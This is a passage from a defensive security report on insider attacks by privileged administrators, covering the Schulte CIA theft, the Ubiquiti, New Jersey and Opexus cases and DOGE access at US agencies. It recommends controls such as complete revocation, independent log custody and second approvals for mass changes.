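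Schulte denied lying. He said his message referred only to Confluence and its related programs, and that he later e-mailed Leonis about his access to the host and asked him to transfer it to someone else. He didn't think Leonis had replied. He also said that he kept administering the host until he resigned in November 2016, and that it still held his key when the FBI seized it the following March. If he was right, he was more candid than prosecutors said, and the CIA's revocation was even worse, because a manager had been told in writing that he still had access to the host and didn't remove it. Even then, he would not have had permission to go back into Confluence.

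### April 20, 2016

On Wednesday the whole division received a message that Confluence would move to a machine run by the network branch. The move would have ended Schulte's access to Confluence through the old host. Prosecutors argued that it also gave him a deadline for using that access.

At about 5:35 that afternoon, Schulte saved a snapshot of Confluence and returned the machine to its state on April 16, before the revocation. Prosecutors said the restored machine accepted his old credentials, and that he used it to reach the backup folder and copy files dated March 3. At 6:51 he restored that afternoon's snapshot, which discarded whatever the machine had recorded in between. He also deleted log files on the host, hundreds of them according to *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District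 of New York.

This worked without anyone breaking Confluence's access rules. In the small firm with the permission table, it would be as if Maria removed Ruth's rights but kept last week's copy of the table, and Ruth could still choose which copy the server used. On the prosecution's account, this was a seizure in the strict sense, though a short one, because Schulte regained administration of a system after its owner had removed him.

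### How investigators reconstructed it

The CIA did not learn of the theft until March 7, 2017, when WikiLeaks began publishing the files, 321 days after they were copied. FBI specialists then examined both the published material and the machines.

The program that backed up Confluence had a fault that left parts of the database unconnected, and the WikiLeaks version had the same fault. Michael Berger, an FBI computer scientist, dated the leaked data to between the afternoon of March 2 and the early morning of March 3, 2016. The CIA still had the matching backup, and its file records showed that somebody opened it at 5:42 or 5:43 p.m. on April 20, a few minutes after Schulte restored the old version of Confluence.

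Schulte objected that the dating did not rule out a later backup as the source. Confluence kept every earlier version of a page, so a later backup would also contain everything from March 3, and WikiLeaks could have extracted the older versions from it. Prosecutors answered that the fault had broken the links needed to recover those versions from a later backup.

The other evidence came largely from Schulte's workstation. Specialists recovered fragments of deleted records showing the commands he had typed. They also found an intact log of his work with the snapshots. Schulte had looked for this log on the host, but it had never been there. Door records and messages to colleagues showed that he was in the office that evening.

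Investigators found no record of a login to the restored machine, a command to copy the files, a storage device connected to his computer or a transfer to WikiLeaks. Prosecutors said that he had erased the evidence. That argument is dangerous because missing evidence could be used this way against anyone. It was stronger here because investigators could show that records had been erased, and because returning Confluence to the afternoon's snapshot would have removed the records of a login and a copy.

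Schulte didn't deny restoring the snapshots or deleting logs, but said this was routine administration. He said he had to return Confluence to its April 20 state to save four days of other people's work. That explains only the second restoration. He never told the jury what maintenance had required restoring the old version, and any repair he made to it would have been lost when he switched back.

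He also argued that nobody could copy 200 gigabytes in 75 minutes. That takes about 45 megabytes a second, which an ordinary modern office network can manage, though he was right that the prosecution never showed how fast DevLAN was. He said that door records placed him near the toilets at 5:45. Prosecutors replied that nobody has to watch a long copy run. His best argument was that about 200 people used a badly secured network and that the government had not ruled them out.

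### Shared passwords and reasonable doubt

The CIA had supplied much of the evidence for that argument. In October 2017 its task force on the leak reported that "users shared systems administrator-level passwords" and that the unit's security had become "woefully lax", according to the Washington Examiner's *Fixation on cyber weapons left CIA hackers vulnerable to leaks*. The task force also found no effective controls on removable media and wrote that the CIA had moved too slowly on safeguards after breaches at other agencies. The NSA's loss of files to Snowden had become public nearly three years before the theft from DevLAN.

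TechTarget quoted the task force's admission that the network had no user monitoring and no robust way to audit its servers. If a hostile state had taken the data and kept quiet, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". Prosecutors had introduced the task force's report as evidence, and Senator Ron Wyden obtained a redacted excerpt from the Justice Department. In *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, published by his office, he argued that Congress had been wrong to exempt intelligence agencies from the cybersecurity rules that bind the rest of the federal government.

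Prosecutors relied on Schulte's open session, his key and the snapshot to explain how he got back into Confluence. They did not say that he used a shared password. Shared passwords mattered more to the question of proof, because a log can't show which of several people used one. This makes it harder to convict a guilty administrator or clear an innocent one, and it is why Schulte read the task force's words to the jury.

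According to The Dissenter's *Jury Finds Former CIA Programmer Guilty Of Leaking CIA Hacking Materials*, his first trial ended in March 2020 with a mistrial on several espionage charges, though the jury found him guilty of contempt of court and lying to the FBI. He represented himself at the second trial and again denied being WikiLeaks' source. On July 13, 2022, the jury convicted him of espionage and computer hacking. Weld reported that a judge overturned an obstruction conviction the following year but upheld most of the others. In September 2023, a third jury convicted him over images of child sexual abuse that the FBI had found on his home computer.

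On February 1, 2024, Judge Jesse Furman sentenced Joshua Schulte to 40 years in prison. More than six of those years were for child sexual abuse images, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which noted that the next-longest sentence in a leak case, apart from Chelsea Manning's court-martial, was 63 months. Prosecutors said the leak had cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars and put its staff at risk. "We will likely never know the full extent of the damage," Furman said (Fortune, 2024).

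### An investigator of his own theft

Nickolas Sharp did not need to recover revoked rights, because his job gave him access to credentials for his employer's servers on the cloud service AWS and on GitHub. The press release *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, calls the employer only "Company-1", but Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023) names it as Ubiquiti.

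In December 2020, while interviewing for a job elsewhere, Sharp used his administrator access to download gigabytes of confidential data. To hide this, he altered the company's log retention policies, which set how long a system keeps its records. According to his indictment, he set AWS to delete certain logs after one day. He also renamed session files to make it look as if his coworkers were responsible.

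When deciding who can tamper with a log, an organisation can easily overlook the retention policy, which sets when the system deletes records. It may forbid administrators to delete records but still let them change this policy. The system then deletes the evidence as part of its daily removal of old records.

Ubiquiti put Sharp on the team that dealt with the breach. In January 2021, while on that team, he sent the company an anonymous ransom note. He demanded 50 Bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million, to return the data and reveal a supposed weakness in Ubiquiti's systems. The company refused, and he published some of the files.

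The company's choice of him was understandable, since administrators usually know a system best. But they are also the people most able to have misused it. An organisation can ask them how the system works without letting them handle the evidence or see the investigators' findings. It can avoid accusing anybody by applying this restriction to everyone who could have used the stolen credentials.

Sharp had hidden his internet address behind a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes a user's traffic through its own computers. His home internet connection failed briefly during the theft, and his real address was exposed afterwards, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. At least one record of the connection had therefore survived, but the company could not have counted on an outage at his home to reveal his address. The FBI searched his home on March 24, 2021, and seized a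 laptop he had used to steal the data.

Several days after the search, he posed as a whistleblower and told journalists that an unknown attacker had gained root access to the company's AWS accounts. Ubiquiti's shares fell by about 20% in two days, a loss of more than $4 billion in market value, which prosecutors blamed on the false stories. Complete logs held by an independent party would have helped the company answer his claims and protected the coworkers he tried to implicate.

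Sharp pleaded guilty in February 2023 to damaging a protected computer, wire fraud and lying to the FBI. The judge rejected his claim that the theft had begun as an "unsanctioned security drill". A drill was unlikely to require him to frame his colleagues or publish the files. On May 10, 2023, she sentenced him to six years in prison and ordered him to pay $1,590,487 in restitution.

### Closing every route together

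The CIA's mistake in April 2016 was to remove Schulte's rights on one machine without asking what else controlled that machine. Ruby Central made a similar mistake nine years later, when it deleted André Arko's personal credentials but left the root password unchanged. A complete revocation starts with a list of every route by which the person holds access:

- accounts in their own name, and any others they created or can reset
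- sessions that are still open
- keys that each machine accepts
- passwords they shared with colleagues or could look up
- rights to restore a backup or snapshot, or to administer the host beneath a virtual machine

The organisation should compile this list from the machines themselves, then check what each route gives access to. On DevLAN, this check would have shown that access to the host gave access to Confluence, and through Confluence to the backups.

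Closing an administrator's access routes one at a time is risky. If a technician changes the keys first, the administrator can use an open session to add a new one, and if the technician ends the session first, the administrator can log in again with the old key. The safer order is to block all new logins to the machine, end the open sessions, replace the keys and shared passwords, look for any account or key that appeared during the work, and only then let people back in. This may interrupt service for an hour, which is one reason organisations prefer to close one route at a time.

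The technicians were right to save a snapshot before a risky change, but it preserved every right they were about to remove. Once the new arrangement works, they should take a fresh snapshot and store the old one where only the new administrators can restore it. If they ever need the old one, they should start it disconnected from the network and revoke those rights again before reconnecting it.

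Someone other than the departing administrator then tests each old access route. The organisation should also set an alarm for any attempt to use the cancelled credentials, since nobody has a good reason to use them. Schulte's two failed logins on April 18 would have set it off two days before the theft.

An organization should tell administrators that it has revoked their rights as soon as the revocation is complete, and should close any remaining gap before they learn of it. The CIA, by contrast, announced the planned move of Confluence while Schulte could still reach it through the old host. These precautions matter at least as much after a dismissal, because a former administrator with a working key could delete systems as well as copy from them.

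An organisation also needs a successor ready, because it can't fully remove the only person who knows how to run a machine, as San Francisco discovered with Terry Childs. Schulte asked the jury who else could have administered the host, since Weber was not a specialist in its operating system. If the CIA had nobody else, that may be why Schulte's key stayed there so long.

Even a thorough list may miss a route that a skilled administrator has hidden. If the organisation has strong reason to suspect one, it may have to rebuild the machine from clean software and copy over only the data. This is expensive and makes little sense after an ordinary resignation.

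### Keeping the records where administrators can't change them

Investigators reconstructed Schulte's actions from fragments and a log he failed to find, and they caught Sharp partly because his internet connection failed. Neither organisation had planned for that evidence to survive. The usual remedy is to copy records of events to a machine that someone else administers. This would have helped both organisations, provided that their administrators also couldn't change the rules for keeping the copies. There are three main choices for who keeps the copies.

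| Who keeps the logs | What an administrator would need in order to tamper with them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A separate team in the organisation | Help from that team, or control of its machines | A root or domain administrator may be able to override the team |
| A separate cloud account | The second account's credentials | The same few people may hold the root passwords of both |
| An outside custodian | Help from another organisation | Cost, delay and the exposure of confidential records |

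A separate team would have suited the CIA best, because the agency could hardly send classified logs to a commercial firm. If the network branch had kept the logs, its staff would have held the records of their own work, because from April 16 they also administered Confluence. A security or audit office with no part in running DevLAN would have been more independent, provided it also ran the machine that stored the logs.

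A second cloud account would have cost Ubiquiti little and would probably have preserved its logs. Sharp could change the retention policies because he could reach the credentials for the systems that held them. If the company had copied its logs to an account that no developer could open, the copies would have remained even after he changed those policies. This protection depends on who holds the second account's root password. A finance director or company lawyer could keep it sealed, as long as the developers couldn't reset it through an e-mail address they administer.

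An outside custodian is most useful when senior managers might want to change the record, or when an organisation is so small that one person administers everything. The organisation can limit what the custodian sees by sending only checksums of the logs. The custodian can then prove that somebody altered a record, but can't restore it, so the organisation still needs a full copy elsewhere. A medium-sized company could reasonably keep the full logs in a separate account and send checksums to its auditor.

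No single person should be able to shorten the log retention period, regardless of who holds the logs. Anyone may propose a shorter period, but the change should require approval from outside the technical staff and apply only to future records. The period also has to be longer than the time it takes to discover a theft. Weber testified that he typically deleted old logs, and Schulte argued that the logs he deleted might have been gone by March 2017 anyway. With a 90-day retention period, even fully protected logs of the theft would have expired in July 2016, almost eight months before the CIA learned of the theft.

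The custodian also needs the right records. Confluence kept its own log inside the virtual machine, so restoring a snapshot replaced the log too. DevLAN needed to send the custodian a record whenever somebody restored a snapshot, opened a backup or changed a retention policy. These events are rare enough for a person to check each one against a work order. On the morning of April 21, 2016, a reviewer would have seen that a developer without administrator rights had restored Confluence twice the evening before, though no task called for it.

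## Slowing mass changes and restoring access: the 2023 New Jersey lockout

Reviewing the logs the next morning can catch an administrator who restores an old snapshot, but it is too late if the administrator has deleted every colleague's account overnight. Daniel Rhyne, an engineer at an industrial company in Somerset County, New Jersey, deleted his colleagues' accounts on the company's Windows network on Saturday, November 25, 2023, two days after Thanksgiving. He then demanded 20 bitcoin, worth about $750,000.

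Rhyne set up the attack in the morning and timed it to start at four in the afternoon. For almost eight hours, any of the company's other domain administrators could have cancelled it if they had known it was there.

### Sixteen days of preparation

Most of the detail comes from the Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* (2024), sworn by FBI agent Timothy Lee. Rhyne was the company's specialist in hosting virtual machines. According to Lee, he entered the headquarters at 6:55 a.m. on November 9, and at 7:38 his laptop was used to open a company spreadsheet of passwords, including one for a domain administrator account.

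The same day, an unauthorised virtual machine appeared on the network. From November 10, its user repeatedly used the administrator account from the spreadsheet to log in to the domain controller, the server that checks users' logins. On November 15, the user put an ordinary administrators' tool for changing passwords on that server. A week later, somebody used the hidden virtual machine to search the web for how to delete a domain account, shut down a computer remotely and clear all Windows logs.

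On November 25, Rhyne's laptop connected from his home at 7:06 a.m. At 7:48, the hidden machine opened a remote desktop session on the domain controller, which allowed that computer to be operated from a distance. Starting at 8:12, the administrator account created about 16 scheduled tasks, commands that Windows runs at a set time. The session ended at about 9:45.

Six of the tasks were set to run that day, starting at 4:00 p.m. They would delete 13 domain administrator accounts and change the passwords for 301 users and the administrator account itself. They would also change the passwords for the local administrator accounts, which control individual computers, on 254 servers and 3,284 workstations. The other tasks would shut down dozens of servers over several days, starting December 3.

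At 4:00 p.m. the company's network administrators began receiving notices of password resets, and they soon found that every other domain administrator account was gone. At 4:44 employees received an e-mail saying that their network had been penetrated. The sender claimed to have deleted the backups and threatened to shut down 40 servers a day for ten days unless the company paid by December 2. Some of this may have been a bluff, since none of the tasks Lee described would have deleted backups or shut down anywhere near 400 servers.

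### What Rhyne admitted

Lee's evidence against Rhyne included the fact that one password, "TheFr0zenCrew!", opened the hidden machine, the 301 users' accounts after the reset, and the e-mail account used to send the ransom demand. Door records and security cameras showed Rhyne arriving at work minutes before his laptop logged in. On several mornings, the laptop then connected to the hidden machine. Web browsing on the laptop stopped whenever browsing on the hidden machine began.

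The Justice Department (2024) announced Rhyne's arrest in Missouri on August 27, 2024, on charges of extortion, intentional damage to a protected computer and wire fraud. He pleaded guilty to the first two on April 1, 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Former Employee of National Industrial Company Pleads Guilty to Crimes* (2026), so no jury weighed this evidence. Townsend (2026), in *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison*, reported in October that Rhyne had received 32 months in federal prison.

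When prosecutors announced the plea, they described unauthorised remote sessions, the ransom e-mail, and scheduled tasks to delete administrator accounts, change passwords and shut down servers. The password spreadsheet, the hidden machine, the web searches, the times of day and the numbers of accounts and computers are allegations from the complaint. The times are probably reliable because they come largely from the company's computer records.

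The extent of the damage is less certain. The administrators saw hundreds of users' passwords change and their own accounts disappear, but Lee wrote only that the tasks "would impact" the servers and workstations. He didn't explain how the company regained control.

The table divides the complaint's timetable into intervals.

| Interval | What happened | What could have stopped or limited it | Cost in an emergency |
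|---|---|---|---|
| November 9 | Rhyne's laptop opened the password spreadsheet | A password vault and a second login factor | Nobody can log in if the vault or the second factor is out of reach |
| November 9–25 (16 days) | The hidden machine repeatedly reached the domain controller | An alert on new machines; administrator logins only from listed computers | False alarms during a rebuild; the listed computers may be down |
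| 7:48–8:12 a.m. (24 minutes) | A session was open but no tasks existed | A call to the on-call administrator about the login | An interruption during an urgent repair |
| 8:12 a.m.–4:00 p.m. (7 hours 48 minutes) | The tasks waited to run | A second approval for deleting administrators; a cap on bulk changes | Slower removal of an intruder; slower mass password resets |
| 4:00–4:44 p.m. (44 minutes) | The tasks began to run and the ransom e-mail followed | An emergency account he couldn't reach | Time to fetch and unseal it |

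### Before the tasks existed

A password vault releases passwords one at a time and records who took each one. That might not have stopped Rhyne, because an infrastructure engineer could have had good reason to take out an administrator's password. A second login factor held by someone else would have been a stronger obstacle. If the vault runs on the network that has failed, nobody can use it to repair the network, so the company also needs a few of the most important passwords on paper in a safe.

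A colleague alerted to the hidden virtual machine would probably have assumed that Rhyne needed it, because he worked with virtual machines as part of his job. To detect the misuse, someone would have had to compare each new machine with a work order. This is feasible in a normal week but not after a disaster, when staff may build fifty machines in a night and dismiss every alert.

A more reliable control would let domain administrators log in only from a few listed computers. According to the Justice Department, the hidden machine was the only system that opened remote desktop sessions to the administrator account between November 10 and November 25. This restriction would have blocked the hidden machine on the first day. Rhyne could still have tried one of the listed computers, but colleagues would have been more likely to notice him there.

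Terry Childs used the same kind of rule against San Francisco by permitting logins from only one computer. The list of permitted computers should therefore include several in different buildings, and removing one should require more than one person. The drawback is that an engineer who is at home when the network fails has to drive to a listed computer instead of using a laptop.

To prevent the attack after 7:48 on the Saturday morning, somebody would have had to notice the login, question it and close the session within 24 minutes. After that, they would have had to find and cancel what Rhyne had scheduled.

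### Seven hours and forty-eight minutes

Organisations sometimes impose a waiting period on dangerous changes so that somebody can object. Rhyne's scheduled tasks in effect gave his employer one, but it made no difference because nobody knew about them. For a waiting period to work, the people who can cancel the change must hear about it at once, and the person who requested it must not be able to remove those people before the period ends. The period must also be longer than the longest stretch when nobody reads the notices. Over Thanksgiving, that stretch could run from Wednesday evening until Monday morning, unless the system phones whoever is on call.

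Deleting the administrator accounts was the most important part of the plan. One trustworthy domain administrator who still had an account could have reset the users' passwords and cancelled the shutdowns due in December. A company that can adopt only one of these controls should require a second person to approve the deletion of any administrator account.

As with Ruth and her permission table, administrators must not be able to change the rule that limits them, so a separate service should hold the only account that can delete administrators. Administrators send requests to the service, which acts only after a second person approves. The people who run the service must not be domain administrators, and everyday administrator accounts need narrower rights than the one Rhyne used. This protection is lost if the service's password ends up in a shared spreadsheet.

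A cap on bulk changes works in a similar way. It has to count the accounts and computers affected rather than tasks, because Rhyne needed only six tasks to reach more than 3,800 of them. If the company had let an administrator change only 20 accounts or computers an hour without a second approval, Rhyne could have changed at most 20 users' passwords by the time of the ransom e-mail. Resetting all 301 would have taken about 15 hours, and the workstations alone would have taken almost a week. The notices would have alerted the other administrators while most of the network was still intact.

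But a cap of 20 would have let him delete all 13 domain administrator accounts in the first minute. A few changes matter so much that no general cap is low enough, so they need their own rule.

Both controls can delay the company when it needs to act fast. If an outside attacker steals everybody's passwords, the company should reset them all immediately, but at 20 an hour, 3,000 resets would take more than six days. A second administrator should therefore be able to lift the cap for one job with a fixed list of accounts. Approval might take 15 minutes with somebody on call, but it could take half a day on a holiday weekend without a rota. A rogue administrator could also invent an emergency, so the approver has to read the list and refuse to include other administrators or the emergency account without a separate check.

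Removing an administrator can be urgent too, for instance when an intruder is using that person's account. The company can let any administrator suspend one colleague immediately, because it can reverse a suspension in seconds. A second suspension on the same day would need approval, and every deletion would need approval and a wait of several days. In a firm with only two administrators, a single suspension would still leave one of them in sole control, so the firm needs a third person, perhaps a director with written instructions, who can lift a suspension.

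### An emergency account that administrators can't delete

Rhyne's tasks removed every domain administrator account except the one he was using. A spare domain administrator account with its password in a safe would therefore not have been enough to get the company back into its network.

To recover more safely, a company could keep copies of its domain controller outside the domain, on storage with separate logins that no domain administrator has. It would seal the storage password and the restore instructions in a safe, and someone outside the technical team would hold the key. After a lockout, two people would open the safe and restore the controller on a clean machine.

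A copy of the controller made after 8:12 that morning would contain Rhyne's scheduled tasks, including the shutdowns due in December. A copy from before November 9 would not have them but would still accept the administrator password from the spreadsheet. As with the CIA's old snapshot, staff should clean up the restored controller before reconnecting it, which here includes deleting any tasks they can't explain.

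Rhyne's leverage depended on how long the company took to restore access. The first shutdowns were due on December 3, eight days after the lockout. If the company could restore its domain controller before then, it could cancel them and would have little reason to pay. It would still have to repair any servers and workstations whose local passwords had changed, but it could do that over the following weeks.

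The sealed account is dangerous because it has no caps or delays. Whoever opens it could repeat Rhyne's attack at full speed, so opening it should require two people and set off an alarm that neither can silence. These precautions can delay access in an emergency. If the only safe is at headquarters and both keyholders are away for Thanksgiving, the company may wait a day to use the account. A second safe at another site and a spare keyholder would shorten the wait. The company can measure the delay by holding a weekend drill without warning the keyholders.

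### Ninety-six databases in 56 minutes

Rhyne was still employed when he attacked, so no dismissal procedure would have stopped him. The twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter attacked just after losing their jobs, and their employer did not have eight hours' warning.

The brothers were engineers at Opexus, a Washington company that provided software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. Both had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015. Opexus missed the convictions when it hired them, although it told CyberScoop that it had run seven-year background checks (*Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*). When it learned of the convictions, it fired the brothers in an online meeting on February 18, 2025.

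The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives the most precise timetable. Opexus disabled Sohaib's Windows account at about 4:50 p.m., roughly when it dismissed the brothers, and cut his remote connection. Sohaib tried to get in at 4:55 and failed, but Muneeb got in at about the same time and told his brother that he was still connected. At 4:56 Muneeb blocked other users from a government database and ordered its deletion. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases, an average of one every 35 seconds.

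According to the indictment, the brothers used an AI tool when they didn't know how to do something, and at 4:59 Muneeb asked it how to clear the system logs after deleting databases.

Other accounts differ on the timing. Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a Bloomberg News investigation, describes a report in which the security firm Mandiant found that Muneeb deleted more than 30 databases while still in the meeting. The Justice Department's press release, *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, says the deletions took "several hours". The indictment is probably the best guide to the speed because it gives the times of individual commands to the minute, but those times are the prosecutors' account.

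The indictment doesn't explain why Muneeb's account still worked. Opexus concluded in an internal report, which Bloomberg reviewed, that the brothers had kept administrative access during the "offboarding" process. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company had not handled the terminations appropriately and had since retrained its human resources staff to follow its standard procedures. Most likely, Opexus had a procedure for cutting access and failed to complete it for one of the two brothers.

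Some of the data was permanently lost. According to Claims Journal, several agencies told people who had requested public records that requests filed over four days starting February 14 had been lost. This would be consistent with the last usable backup dating from about February 14, though Opexus has not confirmed this.

A limit on deletions would have disrupted legitimate work at Opexus much less than a limit on password resets would have at Rhyne's employer, because companies sometimes have to reset thousands of passwords in a hurry but almost never need to delete dozens of live databases in an hour. Opexus could have required a second approval for every such deletion and kept each deleted database recoverable for a month. The main drawback would have been the extra storage required.

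A grand jury indicted the brothers on November 13, 2025, and the Justice Department announced the indictment after their arrest in December. Muneeb pleaded guilty on April 15, 2026, to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. On May 7 a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and possessing firearms as a convicted felon. The court first scheduled Sohaib's sentencing for September 9. By July the Justice Department's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, listed only one date, a sentencing hearing on December 16, 2026, and did not specify which brother it was for.

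### The order of steps at a dismissal

Opexus disabled Sohaib's account at about the time it dismissed him. That was soon enough to stop him, but it left no time to check whether Muneeb's account was disabled too. If the company had cut both brothers' access at 4:40 and had a colleague test their logins at 4:45, it would have found that Muneeb's account still worked before either brother had a reason to use it.

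Even with a waiting period on deletions, a company has to cut administrators' access before telling them they are dismissed. Otherwise they can use that time to switch off the delay, delete the accounts of people who could object, or copy data, which needs no approval. Once their access is cut, the delay gives the company time to find and cancel anything they scheduled earlier.

A company could go through a dismissal in this order:

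1. A few days before, it confirms that somebody else can run the person's systems, and that person looks for unexplained scheduled tasks, new machines and new accounts.
2. Ten minutes before the meeting, the security team removes every route by which the person has access, including open sessions and shared passwords.
3. Somebody else tries the old logins. If any of them works, the meeting waits.
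4. The manager tells the person, on a phone or video link that doesn't depend on a company account.
5. The company locks the person's laptop remotely at the start of the meeting and collects it the same day.

At 6:22 p.m., an hour and a half after his dismissal from Opexus, Muneeb plugged a USB drive into his company laptop and copied about 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Closing his network account would not have protected the files, because they were already on the laptop. Three days later somebody wiped both brothers' laptops by reinstalling the operating systems. Locking the laptops during the meeting would probably have prevented the copying, and collecting them that evening would have preserved the evidence.

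A shared password could also have allowed access to the databases. After his dismissal, Sohaib e-mailed dozens of government employees, claiming that everyone used the same username and password for the databases. If he was right, Opexus would also have had to change that password before the meeting.

Cutting access first can also trigger an attack. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* announced a four-year prison term for a man who planted malicious code on his employer's network. Such code can check whether its author's account still works and do its damage when the account stops working. The company therefore has reason to search the person's systems a few days before cutting access and to have a backup the person can't reach. Leaving the account open would only postpone the danger, since the company has to close it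 eventually.

People who have done nothing wrong may find it humiliating to lose their access before anyone speaks to them. The company can make this less humiliating by following the same procedure for everyone with privileged access, including those who resign on good terms, and by speaking to them within a few minutes of cutting their access. It can also return personal files and contacts afterwards, so nobody needs to log in again to fetch them.

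## Handling orders from the top: administrator access at US agencies in 2025

Opexus wanted to cut off two engineers it no longer trusted. In early 2025, leaders at several US government agencies instead wanted their technical staff to quickly give newcomers broad access to systems that held payment data and personal records.

The newcomers belonged to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Donald Trump set up by executive order on January 20, 2025. Under the order, agency heads had to appoint DOGE teams and give DOGE "full and prompt access" to their unclassified records and computer systems. But the Privacy Act of 1974, which an executive order can't override, limits how agencies may use and disclose personal records. Staff who received an instruction from above therefore had to judge whether it was lawful, often without knowing who had issued it.

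The disputes at the Treasury and the Social Security Administration were mainly about privileged access to read data. The allegation that DOGE staff were to get control of a whole system comes from a smaller agency, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB).

### The Treasury's payment systems

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service handles about 88% of federal payments. Two DOGE employees, Thomas Krause and Marko Elez, wanted to study how it processed them and to identify foreign-aid payments for the State Department to review. Joseph Gioeli, the career official who oversaw the bureau's technology, told a court in *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli* (2025) that the plan required access to the source code, applications and databases of all the payment and accounting systems involved. The bureau had never given one person such broad access.

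The bureau's staff granted a narrower version of the request. Only Elez got direct access, for a project of four to six weeks. He had to use a bureau laptop that logged his activity and blocked USB drives and cloud storage. He was supposed to have read-only access to payment data, and he worked on a copy of the source code that was cut off from the live systems. Krause could look at the systems only while a staff member operated them.

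The bureau then gave Elez more access than it had intended. An administrator gave his account the right to change and delete data in the system that agencies use to certify payments, according to *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Gioeli had sworn that staff discovered this on February 6, the day after Elez used the system in a supervised session. GAO found from the account logs that the error lasted only from January 31 to February 1, so staff had corrected it before Elez first logged in. The logs are better evidence than Gioeli's declaration, which was written while the bureau was still investigating.

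Whoever filled in the access request had changed it several times between "read-only" and "read/write", and the last entry before approval was "read/write". The administrator gave Elez the access the form appeared to specify, and nobody checked whether the new account matched what the approving official had intended.

The data that improperly left the bureau came from a spreadsheet, not through Elez's database access. Krause asked a bureau employee for the spreadsheet, which listed payments by the US Agency for International Development and named more than 350 people, and passed it to Elez. On January 30, the day before he got access to the payment data, Elez e-mailed the spreadsheet to two DOGE employees at another agency without the required approval. He protected the file with a password but put the password in the same e-mail. The bureau's leak-prevention software was set up mainly to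 catch data going outside the government, so staff found the e-mail only when they examined his laptop after he resigned on February 6.

Krause viewed systems over employees' shoulders, which was a more cautious form of access but left a poorer record. The logs recorded which employee had opened a system but not that Krause was watching, so the bureau couldn't give GAO a complete list of what he had seen.

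GAO judged that the bureau had fully implemented only five of 14 security controls for the DOGE team, one of which turned out not to apply. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026) is compatible with that finding because it examined a different question, whether staff had followed the access procedures for 20 users of the payment systems. They had done so for 19. The exception, evidently Elez, had backing from senior officials. He had skipped the bureau's normal onboarding and received its rules of behaviour only after he had access.

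Politicians described the results more strongly than the auditors did. Representative Richard Neal said that GAO had "confirmed our worst fears", according to Government Executive (2026), and senators called the access improper in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). But GAO found that the bureau had followed its procedure for approving Elez's access, and it found no evidence that he had changed any data. The bureau agreed with three of GAO's six recommendations. It argued that its exit procedures didn't apply to Elez because the Treasury employed him, not the bureau. The Treasury hadn't given him an exit interview either.

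A court barred the DOGE team from the payment systems from February 8 to April 11, 2025, and then allowed access under conditions.

### The National Labor Relations Board

The NLRB handles disputes between employers, workers and unions, so its files contain confidential evidence from all of them. Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025) includes a sworn declaration by Daniel Berulis, who worked on the agency's cloud systems. He said an assistant chief information officer told him on March 3, 2025 that DOGE staff were to have "tenant owner" accounts, which are comparable to a root account for everything the agency keeps in the cloud. According to Berulis, agency staff were told not to log or record the creation of these accounts, and not to resist DOGE or deny it access.

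Berulis normally had to give a reason and get approval each time he wanted administrator rights, and the most powerful role he could request lasted an hour at most. The NLRB also had ready-made roles for auditors, but he said the suggestion to use them was "not open to discussion". He heard the instructions second-hand, and his declaration doesn't identify who issued them.

He reported a ban on recording the creation of the accounts, not on recording everything their users did. The difference might have been small in practice, because a tenant owner can hide, redirect or sometimes delete the other logs.

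Over the next few days Berulis found monitoring tools switched off, gaps in the logs and about 10 gigabytes of unexplained outgoing data. He reported more than 20 blocked attempts to log in from a Russian internet address, apparently with the correct password for a new account. He thought an insider had probably taken data, but acknowledged that he couldn't prove what data had left or which accounts DOGE had used. He also wrote that the NLRB had too many generic administrator accounts that nobody audited, which means someone else could have been responsible.

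In late March the agency's head of security decided to report the matter to US-CERT, the federal team that responds to computer security incidents. According to Berulis, instructions came from above on April 3 or 4 to drop the report. He took his evidence to Congress and the Office of Special Counsel instead.

NPR (2025) reported that the NLRB denied DOGE had requested or received access, and said it had investigated and found no breach. A White House spokesperson told NPR that DOGE's team had been "extremely public and transparent". The NLRB later told GAO that DOGE first made contact on April 15, more than a month after DOGE staff had arrived by Berulis's account.

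Congress's auditors haven't resolved this conflict. A second GAO report with the same main title, *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), covers only April 16 to July 25, 2025, because the NLRB's inspector general was already investigating the events of March. During that period, two DOGE employees were assigned to the agency. One was to have an account that could create users, set their rights and purge documents in a personnel system. GAO found no sign that either logged in, and the agency said they never collected their laptops. Requests for access to three of the seven systems they wanted were only verbal, and the NLRB had no record of the access level requested.

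The agency deleted the two employees' accounts on the personnel systems in August 2025, before GAO asked to see them. GAO could no longer check what rights the accounts had carried, but it still had the sign-in logs for the main network accounts. The deleted accounts dated from late April, so they would have revealed little about March. A Wired article quoted in BeSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026) overstates the deletion by describing it as the loss of records showing what DOGE had accessed and when. Closing unused accounts is good practice, but the agency should have saved a copy of their settings first.

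The inspector general opened the investigation in May 2025, NPR reported, and it was still open in July 2026. Nobody has yet publicly confirmed or disproved Berulis's detailed, sworn allegations about the tenant-owner accounts.

### The Social Security Administration

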